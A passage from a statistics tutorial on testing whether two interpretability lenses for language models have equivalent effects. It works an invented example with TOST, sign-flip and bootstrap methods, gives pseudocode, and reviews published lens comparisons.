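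## A complete test worked with numbers

Suppose lens A is the reference and lens B is a substitute that takes less computation to fit. All figures for the lenses in this section are invented. A researcher tests both lenses on ten target words, with five prompts per word, and treats each word as a family. The researcher applies both lenses' pushes at the same layer and with the same length. Lens A raises the target's log-probability by 2.00 nats on average, far more than random directions do. The researcher fixed the margin δ at 0.20 nats before the experiment.

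We first average the paired differences within each family. For the first word, the five prompts give differences of 0.10, 0.20, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10 nats, which average 0.12. The table lists the averages for all ten words.

| Family | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B (nats) | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

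### The interval and the two one-sided tests

The ten averages add up to 0.40, and their squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.0558. Therefore

$$\bar d = \frac{0.40}{10} = 0.04, \qquad s_F = \sqrt{\frac{0.0558}{9}} = 0.079, \qquad \frac{s_F}{\sqrt{10}} = 0.025.$$

Lens B's average effect is 1.96 nats, or 98% of lens A's. With nine degrees of freedom, the 95th percentile of Student's distribution is 1.833, so the 90% interval is

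$$0.04 \pm 1.833 \times 0.0249 = [-0.006,\ 0.086].$$

The whole interval lies inside ±0.20, so the lenses pass. The test statistics lead to the same result:

$$T_- = \frac{0.04 + 0.20}{0.0249} = 9.6, \qquad T_+ = \frac{0.04 - 0.20}{0.0249} = -6.4.$$

The larger of the two p-values, from $T_+$, is about 0.00006. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists, recommends reporting only this one.

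The lenses would have passed with any margin above 0.086 nats, so the result also holds for a reader who needs agreement within 0.10 nats. If the researcher had not fixed a margin beforehand, 0.086 would be only an exclusion bound in Zhang and Yang's sense, and the researcher could not declare the lenses equivalent.

### The sign-flip tests

Ten families have 1,024 possible sets of signs, few enough to count exactly. Ignoring their signs, the ten differences add up to 0.74 nats. Families 2, 5 and 8 are negative and account for 0.17 of this, so the observed total is 0.74 − 2 × 0.17 = 0.40. Any set of signs gives a total of at least 0.40 if its negative families account for 0.17 or less. There are 78 such sets, and another 78 with every sign reversed, so

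$$p = \frac{156}{1024} = 0.15.$$

A paired t-test gives 0.14. The difference is not significant, and since the lenses also passed TOST, the verdict is "equivalent".

Of the 156 sets, 22 tie with the observed result. A program can miss these ties because computers store decimals such as 0.12 inexactly. Missing all but the observed set and its reverse would lower the p-value to 0.13. Subtracting a tiny tolerance from the observed value before comparing prevents this.

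In the equivalence version of the test, adding 0.20 to every family average makes all ten positive, and subtracting 0.20 makes all ten negative. In each case, only the unflipped set out of the 1,024 possible sign assignments is as extreme as the data, so both p-values are 1/1024, or about 0.001. With a margin of 0.10 nats, the larger p-value would be 0.021 from sign flips and 0.020 from TOST, so the two methods agree closely on these data.

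Leaving out each family in turn shows whether the verdict depends on any one of them. Zhang and colleagues did this with the software problems in one of their experiments, and their estimate of −6.8 percentage points stayed between −7.6 and −6.0. Here, leaving out each of the ten words gives average differences between 0.028 and 0.056 nats, and the upper end of the interval never reaches 0.10, so the conclusion that the difference is small doesn't depend on any one word. But the conclusion that its direction is unclear depends on family 5. Without that family, the sign-flip p-value falls to 22/512, or 0.043, and the verdict becomes "detectably different but negligible".

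### The bootstrap interval

Resampling the ten families gives a 90% percentile interval of about 0.00 to 0.08 nats, about 15% narrower than the $t$ interval. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) explains that percentile intervals are too narrow in small samples, so the common practice of using the bootstrap for small samples and classical methods for large ones is backward.

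Hesterberg's correction is to read off percentiles further from the middle. For a 90% interval, the lower one is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\tfrac{F}{F-1}}\;t_{F-1}\right),$$

where $t_{F-1}$ is the multiplier from the $t$ interval. With ten families this is $\Phi(-1.93)$, so the researcher uses the 2.7th and 97.3rd percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th. The corrected interval is about as wide as the $t$ interval. Either interval lies well inside the margin here, so the choice doesn't affect the verdict.

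### A lens with perfect correlation that fails

Lens C is another substitute, and its effect is exactly 1.25 times lens A's on every item. The difference between A and C is therefore −0.25 times A's effect, with a mean of −0.50 nats. If lens A's ten family averages have a standard deviation of 0.4 nats, the ten family differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 nats, and their mean has a standard error of 0.032 nats. All ten differences are negative, so a two-sided sign-flip test gives the smallest p-value possible with ten families.

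| | Lens B | Lens C |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with lens A | 0.98 | 1 |
| Concordance with lens A | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Average difference, A minus substitute (nats) | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| 90% interval | −0.006 to 0.086 | −0.56 to −0.44 |
| Sign-flip p-value | 0.15 | 2/1024 = 0.002 |
| Verdict | Equivalent | Different |

Lens B's correlation and concordance were calculated assuming that its differences from A are unrelated to A's effects. Even if they are related, the correlation must be at least 0.98, because the differences vary much less than A's effects do.

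A researcher who chose the substitute with the higher correlation would pick lens C, which makes the target about 1.65 times as probable as lens A does. The interval for C lies completely outside the margin, so C also meets the stricter definition of a difference that Sujit and colleagues use. The concordance coefficient ranks the two substitutes correctly here, but a reader can't tell from a value of 0.61 that the gap is half a nat.

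Lens C might still be usable with a weaker push. If effects are proportional to the length of the push, shortening it by 20% would bring C's effect down to A's. The researcher would have to confirm this on new items, because the data used to choose the correction can't also be used to test it.

A comparison that ought to fail is a useful check on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) included one in a study of language models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks. It compared the loss (the average negative log-probability per token) of models that choose the sub-networks in different ways. With a margin of 0.03, all ten pairs of models using one family of methods, cosine routing, were equivalent. A model with a different method, a linear router, failed because its loss was 0.033 lower than that of the best cosine-routing model, with an interval from 0.025 to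 0.041. The paper also reports that all ten pairs pass at a margin of 0.05, but the linear router would pass at that margin too, so the check supports only the narrower margin.

### The same test with three families

Now suppose that the researcher had tested only the words in families 4, 5 and 6, with differences of 0.15, −0.10 and 0.04 nats. The average is 0.03, almost the same as before, but the standard error is 0.072. With two degrees of freedom the multiplier rises to 2.92, and the interval becomes

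$$0.03 \pm 2.92 \times 0.0723 = [-0.18,\ 0.24].$$

The upper end of the interval is outside the margin, and the TOST p-value is 0.072. The sign-flip test for a difference gives a p-value of 6/8, or 0.75. The result is inconclusive, even though the same two lenses passed with ten families.

The interval is 4.6 times as wide as before. Having fewer families accounts for a factor of 1.8. The larger multiplier accounts for a factor of 1.6, and so does the greater spread of these three averages, which include the highest and lowest of the ten. Half the interval's width is 0.21 nats, so the lenses would have failed the test even if the average difference had been zero. Lakens warns of this problem with small samples.

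The shifted sign-flip tests can't show equivalence here, because with three families their smallest possible p-value is 1/8. The percentile bootstrap gives an interval of about −0.05 to 0.11 nats, which fits inside the margin, so a reader could wrongly conclude that three words were enough. Any three averages inside the margin would pass, however much they varied, because resampled averages can't fall outside the range of the original three.

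A different choice of three words could have given a very different impression. Families 3, 7 and 9 have differences of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.06 nats. Their $t$ interval, 0.05 to 0.11, would pass TOST but does not contain the ten-family average of 0.04. With three families, the estimated standard deviation depends heavily on which ones the researcher picks.

Guo and colleagues tested whether two of their experimental conditions were equivalent, using only three paired runs. Both one-sided tests were significant at a margin of 5 percentage points, but the researchers call the equivalence claim only suggestive. They saved the outcomes for 5,000 puzzles in each condition but did not record which outcomes belonged to the same puzzle, so they could not run the stronger paired test they recommend. A researcher comparing lenses can avoid this problem by saving an identifier for the test item with every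 result.

### Pseudocode

The procedure below uses the $t$ interval for equivalence and the exact sign-flip test for a difference. It assumes that all families have equal weight.

```
before the experiment: fix delta, items, families and push length

for each item i:
    base  = log p(target), no intervention
    eA[i] = log p(target), lens A - base
    eB[i] = log p(target), lens B - base
    d[i]  = eA[i] - eB[i]

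if eA is not clearly above the random directions: stop

for each family f:
    D[f] = mean of d[i] over the items in f

F    = number of families
m    = mean(D)
se   = sd(D) / sqrt(F)              # sd divides by F - 1
t    = 95th percentile of Student's t, F - 1 df
low  = m - t * se
high = m + t * se
equivalent = (low > -delta) and (high < delta)

count = 0
for each of the 2^F sets of signs s:
    if |mean(s * D)| >= |m| - 1e-12: count = count + 1
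p = count / 2^F
different = (p <= 0.05)

if equivalent and not different: "equivalent"
if equivalent and different:     "different but negligible"
if not equivalent and different: "different"
if neither:                      "inconclusive"
```

The `ttost_paired` function in the Python library statsmodels can do most of this. It takes two lists of paired values and the two limits. Each list should contain one lens's family averages. If the lists contain single items, the function will treat paraphrases of one prompt as independent.

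For the sign flips, SciPy's *permutation_test* needs the setting `permutation_type='samples'`, which exchanges the two lenses' results within each pair. The default, `'independent'`, would break up the pairs. *resampling tutorial 2b* shows that exchanging results within pairs gives the same p-value as flipping the signs of their differences. It sets the number of resamples to infinity to get an exact result, but this is too slow for forty families.

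In R, *boot_t_TOST* offers studentised, basic and percentile bootstrap intervals. The basic interval reflects the percentile interval around the estimate. Hesterberg advises against it because it is as narrow as the percentile interval in small samples and is asymmetric in the wrong direction when the data are skewed. The function also accepts margins in standard deviations, but its documentation strongly recommends raw units. A margin of one standard deviation would be 0.079 nats for the ten families and 0.125 nats for the three, so the test would be more lenient for the more variable data.

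*An Introduction to t_TOST* (Caldwell, 2025) works through a real data set that also has ten pairs, which makes it useful for checking an implementation. Ten patients each took two sleeping drugs, and the first added 1.58 fewer hours of sleep on average than the second. With a margin of half an hour, the paired analysis gives a 90% interval of −2.29 to −0.87 hours, a TOST p-value of 0.99 and a p-value of 0.003 for a difference, so the drugs differ. Treating the same numbers as two separate groups widens the interval to −3.05 to −0.11 hours and raises the p-value for a difference to 0.079, which makes the result inconclusive.

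### Reporting the result

A report needs the estimate, the interval, the margin and the conditions of the test. For lenses A and B, a suitable sentence would be:

> Across ten target words (five prompts each), lens A raised the target's log-probability by an average of 0.04 nats more than lens B (90% t interval −0.006 to 0.086; TOST p < 0.001; exact sign-flip p = 0.15). This interval lies within the ±0.20 nat margin we fixed beforehand, so the lenses are functionally equivalent for these prompts at the layer and push length tested.

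For the three-family experiment, the same sentence would end differently:

The interval (−0.18 to 0.24 nats) extends beyond the margin of ±0.20 and includes zero, so the experiment established neither equivalence nor a difference.

Lakens advises that an abstract claiming equivalence should state the bounds, since readers may disagree about which differences matter. The report should also explain why the margin was chosen. Zhang and colleagues disclose that their archived materials document a margin of 10 percentage points but contain no rationale for it based on deployment costs or power, so readers must judge for themselves whether a loss of 9 points would be negligible.

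Other researchers can check the calculation only if they have the inputs. Singh's protocol for testing compressed models records the random seeds, the test item identifiers, the indices of the calibration text and the software environment. For a lens, the calibration text corresponds to the text used to fit it. Singh also requires results from five calibration samples, which correspond to five refits of a lens. The sentence above covers only one fit of each lens.

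The sentence also covers only one target token. Zhang and Yang caution that their bounds don't limit how much small differences can add up when a process runs repeatedly. If lens A had the same 0.04-nat advantage at every token of a 20-token answer, the total would be 0.8 nats, and the answer would be 2.2 times as probable under lens A as under lens B.

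## What published lens comparisons show

No published study appears to have compared two lenses using the full procedure of paired log-probability effects, resampling by family and two one-sided tests. The J-lens dates only from July 2026, so researchers have had little time to run such a study. Existing comparisons measure other outcomes, such as how often an intervention produces the intended answer or how often a word appears near the top of a readout. Several of them still report enough counts to estimate how large a difference the data exclude.

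### Pushes, swaps and ablations

Zahedi and colleagues found the largest differences when they compared logit-lens and J-lens directions in Gemma-3-4B-it on four tasks: naming capitals, matching products to companies, giving antonyms and translating English words into French. In one experiment, they pushed the activation at the last token towards a chosen word, using a push equal in length to the activation, and checked whether that word became the model's top prediction. The logit-lens push worked best at layers 7 to 9, where it succeeded on every item and the J-lens push succeeded on at most 7%. The J-lens push first reached 90% between layers 22 and 30, depending on the task.

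The swaps on capitals mentioned earlier, made at the country's own token, gave the opposite result, succeeding on 73 of 100 pairs with the J-lens and 2 with the logit lens. An exact McNemar test, which is a sign-flip test for successes and failures, gave a p-value of $1.5 \times 10^{-19}$. The test uses only the pairs where one lens succeeded and the other failed. Given the two totals, the p-value fits only if no pair succeeded with both lenses.

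For products and companies, the J-lens succeeded on 45% of pairs and the logit lens on 16%, with a p-value of $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$. If there were again 100 pairs, both lenses succeeded on 7, only the J-lens on 38 and only the logit lens on 9. The logit lens works on some pairs where the J-lens fails, so it is not just a weaker version of the J-lens.

Zahedi and colleagues explain the reversal by what the two directions represent. For the same word, the directions are nearly perpendicular through layer 12. A logit-lens direction added at the last token passes up the residual stream almost unchanged, and the model outputs the word. Later layers usually turn a J-lens direction into the word, which makes the direction more useful at a token that later tokens still have to attend to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that the logit and tuned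 lenses are largely not useful for interventions. The push experiment suggests that this claim is too strong for the logit lens.

Unlike the two pushes, the two swaps probably differed in length, so some of the gap on capitals may come from length instead of direction. Length alone does not make a swap work, since a random edit as long as the J-lens swap succeeded on at most 1% of fact-lookup pairs.

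Countries may also recur across the 100 pairs, which would make the pairs dependent. Treating them as independent gives a 90% interval of about 63 to 79 percentage points for the difference in success rates on capitals. Grouping by country would probably widen the interval, but not nearly enough to change the conclusion that the lenses differ.

Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using prompts where the model must work out an intermediate concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. They removed each lens's direction for that concept and measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction caused roughly twice the divergence of removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Swapping one intermediate concept for another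 also changed the top answer more often with the J-lens, in all three model sizes they tested.

These ablations also didn't match the lengths of the components they removed. For small changes, removing a component 1.4 times as long would be enough to double the divergence. The divergence also doesn't show which words became more or less likely. The results are good evidence that the J-lens finds more influential directions on these tasks, but they don't give an average difference in nats for a particular target.

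Another experiment in the same paper did rescale every change to the same size, and the effect still depended strongly on direction. Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept from the activations on a prompt asking about it, then separated out the part that a combination of 16 J-lens directions could reproduce. Swaps along the J-lens directions brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials, compared with 59% for swaps along the reproducible part and 5% for swaps along the remainder.

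When they instead injected the concept and asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought, the reproducible part worked nearly as often as the pure J-lens direction. But the comparison used each vector at its own most effective strength, so it does not show that one could replace the other at the same strength.

The logit and tuned lenses are the more promising candidates for equivalence in these results. Both had about half the J-lens's ablation effect on multi-step questions, and their directions had a cosine similarity of around 0.9 in the early layers. A researcher who wanted to intervene with tuned-lens directions might be able to use the logit lens instead and skip the training. But the two lenses' average effects could still differ noticeably, and nobody seems to have tested whether the difference falls within a set margin.

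The similarity between the two lenses' directions at a given depth also differs between models. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the cosine between logit-lens and J-lens directions had risen to around 0.7 a little past the middle of the model. In Gemma, it was 0.31 at layer 20 of 34, about the same relative depth. The Gemma figure is an average over 203 words, while the Sonnet figure covers the whole vocabulary, so the choice of words may account for some of the gap.

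### A null result from 25 prompts

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, come closest to claiming that two lenses are interchangeable for interventions. They studied Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained mostly on Italian and English text. They took 25 facts and presented a falsehood about each in five ways, for example by asking how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has. The model gave a wrong answer on 29 of the 125 prompts. On 25 of those 29 prompts, the J-lens still ranked the true word among its top ten somewhere in a band of later layers.

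For these 25 prompts, Davide and Collovà removed the direction of the false word throughout the band and let the model answer again. Removing the J-lens direction restored the true word in 13 cases, and removing the logit-lens direction restored it in 12. Nine of the answers were identical under the two lenses. The J-lens alone succeeded on three prompts and the logit lens alone on two (p = 1.00). They conclude that someone who wants only the intervention can skip fitting the J-lens.

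The data don't show that the two lenses have the same effect within any narrow margin. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a rough 90% $t$ interval from −12 to 20. The J-lens restored the true word in 52% of cases, so the logit lens could be missing more than a third of that effect. The 20-point figure is only an exclusion bound in Zhang and Yang's sense.

If the two lenses still disagreed on one prompt in five but had no true difference overall, a test would need about 170 independent prompts to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 points. Prompts about the same fact would not count as independent. Davide and Collovà recognise this elsewhere in the paper by pairing their tests by fact.

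The outcome measure adds to the uncertainty. The counts of 13 and 12 come from searching the answers for the true word, so they can include false answers that name the right entity. Two people read the J-lens answers and settled on 11 corrections. They did not judge the logit-lens answers, so the measurement error could easily be larger than the one-case difference between the lenses.

Log-probability effects would have extracted more information from the same 25 prompts.

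### Differences in what lenses read

Davide and Collovà also compared the two lenses as readouts and reached the opposite conclusion. Of the 29 wrong answers, the J-lens had the true word in its top ten for 25 and the logit lens for 21. All four disagreements favoured the J-lens, which gives a p-value of 0.125, the lowest possible with four.

Davide and Collovà say that this test does not establish the gap, but they call the two lenses "not interchangeable" for reading. They point out that the J-lens was ahead in all four bands of layers they examined. But the counts in every band came from the same prompts, so this is weaker support than four separate experiments would be.

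The result also depends on the cut-off. In the four disputed cases, the true word ranked 8th or 9th under the J-lens and between 17th and 21st under the logit lens. This difference is modest but consistent, and the top-ten cut-off counts it as four successes for the J-lens and four failures for the logit lens. With a top-25 cut-off, both lenses would have succeeded in all four cases.

The paper treats one non-significant result as evidence of a difference and another as evidence of no difference. By the standards of the earlier sections, both are inconclusive. A rough 90% interval runs from 3 to 25 percentage points for the readout comparison and from −12 to 20 for the intervention. These intervals overlap too much for the experiment to show that the choice of lens matters more for reading than for intervening.

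A replication attempt on GPT-2 used 60 prompts to measure how highly each lens ranked the token the model was about to predict. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

A lens can do well in rankings of this kind by favouring common tokens. In the same experiment, a constant term in the output step that both lenses share correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Removing the term changed both lenses' ranks drastically but left the logit lens ahead. Keeping only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries then seemed to put the J-lens ahead at 7 of 11 layers, but its top-ranked tokens across all 60 prompts came from a set of only nine, all filler such as commas and spaces.

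The GPT-2 result is also weaker evidence against the J-lens than it seems. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, too, the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at matching the model's next-token prediction through most of the network, and the tuned lens was the best. But removing J-lens directions had about twice the effect on multi-step questions, so ranking the lenses by causal effect nearly reversed the order.

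Zahedi and colleagues found that the two lenses' readouts nearly agreed in one test. They checked whether each lens ranked the answer to a factual question first at some point in the question, before the model had written any reasoning. Among correctly answered questions, the logit lens did so for 89% and the J-lens for 92%, and both figures rose to 96% when they counted the top five words. Some of these questions asked for capitals, a subject on which the two lenses' swaps had success rates 71 percentage points apart.

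A probe can also detect information that its direction does not control. Davide and Collovà trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes an activation as input, to tell true premises from false ones, and it was right 77% of the time at its best layer. Removing the probe's direction in the band of later layers restored the true word on none of the 25 prompts, while removing the J-lens direction restored it on 11, by human judgement. The probe was about 61% accurate in that band, so the contrast is somewhat smaller than the 77% figure implies, but still large.

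### Results that survive a change of lens

Researchers who use one lens often check whether their conclusions hold under another. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this while studying whether safety training removes dangerous concepts from a model or only stops the model from expressing them. The study compared two versions of each model. Both had the same safety training, but one was first trained on harmful examples. They refused dangerous requests about equally often. At several points in each answer, the researchers counted how many of the lens's top 20 words named a harmful goal or method. The main result was the count for the version trained on harmful examples minus the count for the other version.

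They repeated the measurement with other lenses on the same 800 prompts and the same saved answers. The table gives the difference in counts.

| Lens | Qwen1.5-0.5B | Qwen1.5-4B | Qwen1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens fitted separately to each version | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| J-lens fitted once, to the original model | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |
| Logit lens | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |

The logit lens gave a smaller difference for every model, and all three 95% intervals for the J-lens's advantage were above zero. These intervals reflect variation among prompts for a single training run of each model, so they support the conclusion that the two readouts differ for those runs but are less informative about new runs.

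Yang and colleagues describe the result from the shared lens as preserved because the difference stays positive. However, the difference is about 2.5 times as large as with separately fitted lenses for the 4B model, and 2.4 times as large for the 7B model. A laboratory might prefer the shared lens, since the 18 separate fits took about 131 GPU-hours, or seven hours each. It could use the shared lens to tell which version of a model has the higher count, but it could not treat the two lenses' measurements as interchangeable. It is unclear which measurement is more accurate, since separate fits change the lens along with the model.

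The lenses for the 4B model were also refitted on three separate samples of text. The new differences in counts were close to the original, and each had a 95% interval above zero, so the effect was detected in every refit. Those intervals are little help in judging how closely the refits agree with the original result, because a refit that gave half the original difference could also have an interval above zero. Testing agreement requires subtracting the original difference from each refit's difference and comparing the interval for the result against a margin.

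The logit lens gives a useful upper limit on such a margin. Its result for the 4B model was 0.069 below the J-lens's, so a wider margin would treat the difference between the two lenses as negligible. A stricter choice would be 10% of the original difference, or 0.012 words. By the formula from the section on one-sided tests, 800 independent prompts give an 80% chance of passing at that margin only if the per-prompt difference between two fits has a standard deviation below about 0.12 words. That may be achievable, because both fits read the same activations.

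*Surrogate Fidelity*, a study of when an open model can help explain a closed one, makes a similar check. Its main analysis reads the layers with a logit lens. The researchers repeated that analysis with tuned lenses on the same 100 test prompts and found no sign that the choice of lens had a significant effect. They resampled whole prompts rather than the 569 segments within them. They call the check exploratory because it used one random seed and only some of the layers.

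The comparison appears as one curve for each lens. The uncertainty in each curve is not enough to work out a margin, because the interval for the difference also depends on how correlated the two lenses' results are. Subtracting one lens's result from the other's within each resample would give that interval directly.

If two lenses have the same average effect, the same sample-size formula gives 100 independent prompts an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a margin of about 0.29 standard deviations of the paired differences. If that standard deviation were 0.3 nats, the margin would be about 0.09 nats, which would be strict enough for many purposes. This check is therefore limited more by its analysis than by its number of prompts.

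For someone with limited compute, the most important question is whether a J-lens fitted on a few prompts has the same effect as one fitted on many. The most relevant data come from Gurnee and colleagues, who fitted lenses on 1 to 1,000 sequences and measured the ablation effect of each. They describe the improvement beyond 10 sequences as modest. They also found that several ways of computing the Jacobian gave fairly consistent results, although blocking derivatives through the attention pattern could increase the causal effect.

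"Modest" and "fairly consistent" could both describe a difference of 10% or more, and a researcher might or might not accept a difference that large. Zahedi and colleagues could answer the question more directly by running their pushes with a 25-prompt and a 1,000-prompt J-lens, at a strength that keeps the target's probability well below 1. They would only need to record the target's log-probability and group the items by word.

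### An equivalence test on two probes

The closest published use of TOST is in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026), which tests whether a model's middle layers contain information about its errors that its confidence doesn't already provide. Carmichael trained probes to pick out tokens that the model predicts worse than its confidence would suggest. The outcome measure is the partial correlation between a probe's score and the model's loss on each token, controlling for the model's confidence and the length of the activation. In the Pythia models, this correlation was between 0.21 and 0.38 where the information survived training and about 0.10 where it did not.

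Carmichael compared a linear probe with a small neural network that has one extra layer, and reports that the two were equivalent across ten models at a margin of ±0.03. That margin is narrow enough to be useful because it is about a tenth of a typical healthy score and much smaller than the gap between healthy and collapsed models.

Another comparison in the paper shows that the claim depends on the version of the network. Carmichael tried several settings for the network, chose the best on one set of text and tested it on another. The tuned network scored higher than the linear probe in all ten models in this comparison, by 0.014 to 0.067. The average gain was 0.038, with a 90% $t$ interval of 0.028 to 0.048 if the models are treated as independent. Because the interval extends beyond the margin of 0.03 and the sign-flip p-value is 2/1024, or 0.002, the verdict for the tuned network is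 "different".

Five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family, so they may not count as independent. Averaging within the five families first gives an interval of 0.018 to 0.046, which also fails to show equivalence for the tuned network. The sign-flip p-value rises to 0.063, the lowest possible with five families, so the formal verdict becomes "inconclusive". The reported pass applies only to a network with matched settings. Similarly, a pass for one fitted lens would not cover a better-fitted version.

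Carmichael also states that the outcome measures what a linear readout can extract, not what the model uses. The study is a good precedent for testing readouts against a numerical margin, but meeting the margin on this outcome doesn't establish functional equivalence.

The table gives the verdict that the data support for each comparison. Only Carmichael's comparison includes an equivalence margin. The unit column lists the unit that each analysis could reasonably treat as independent, which is sometimes broader than the unit in the paper.

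| Study | Comparison and outcome | What was paired | Independent unit | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zahedi and colleagues | Logit lens and J-lens, success of pushes and swaps | Same items, layer and token | Word or country | None | Different |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Three lenses, KL divergence after ablation and success of swaps | Same prompts | Prompt | None | J-lens effects larger on average; no equivalence verdict |
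| Davide and Collovà | Logit lens and J-lens, true word restored | Same 25 prompts | Fact | None | Inconclusive |
| Davide and Collovà | Logit lens and J-lens, true word in top ten | Same 29 wrong answers | Fact | None | Inconclusive |
| Yang and colleagues | Logit lens and J-lens, count of harmful words | Same prompts and answers | Prompt, within one training run | None | Different |
| Yang and colleagues | J-lens refits, count of harmful words | Same prompts and answers | Prompt and fit | None | Needs an interval for the difference between fits |
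| *Surrogate Fidelity* | Logit and tuned lenses, layer-by-layer results | Same 100 prompts | Prompt | None | Needs an interval for the difference between lenses |
| Carmichael | Linear probe and neural network with matched settings, partial correlation | Same ten models | Model family | ±0.03 | Equivalent as reported, for readout only |
| Carmichael | Linear probe and tuned neural network, partial correlation | Same ten models | Model family | ±0.03, applied here | Inconclusive by family; different by model |
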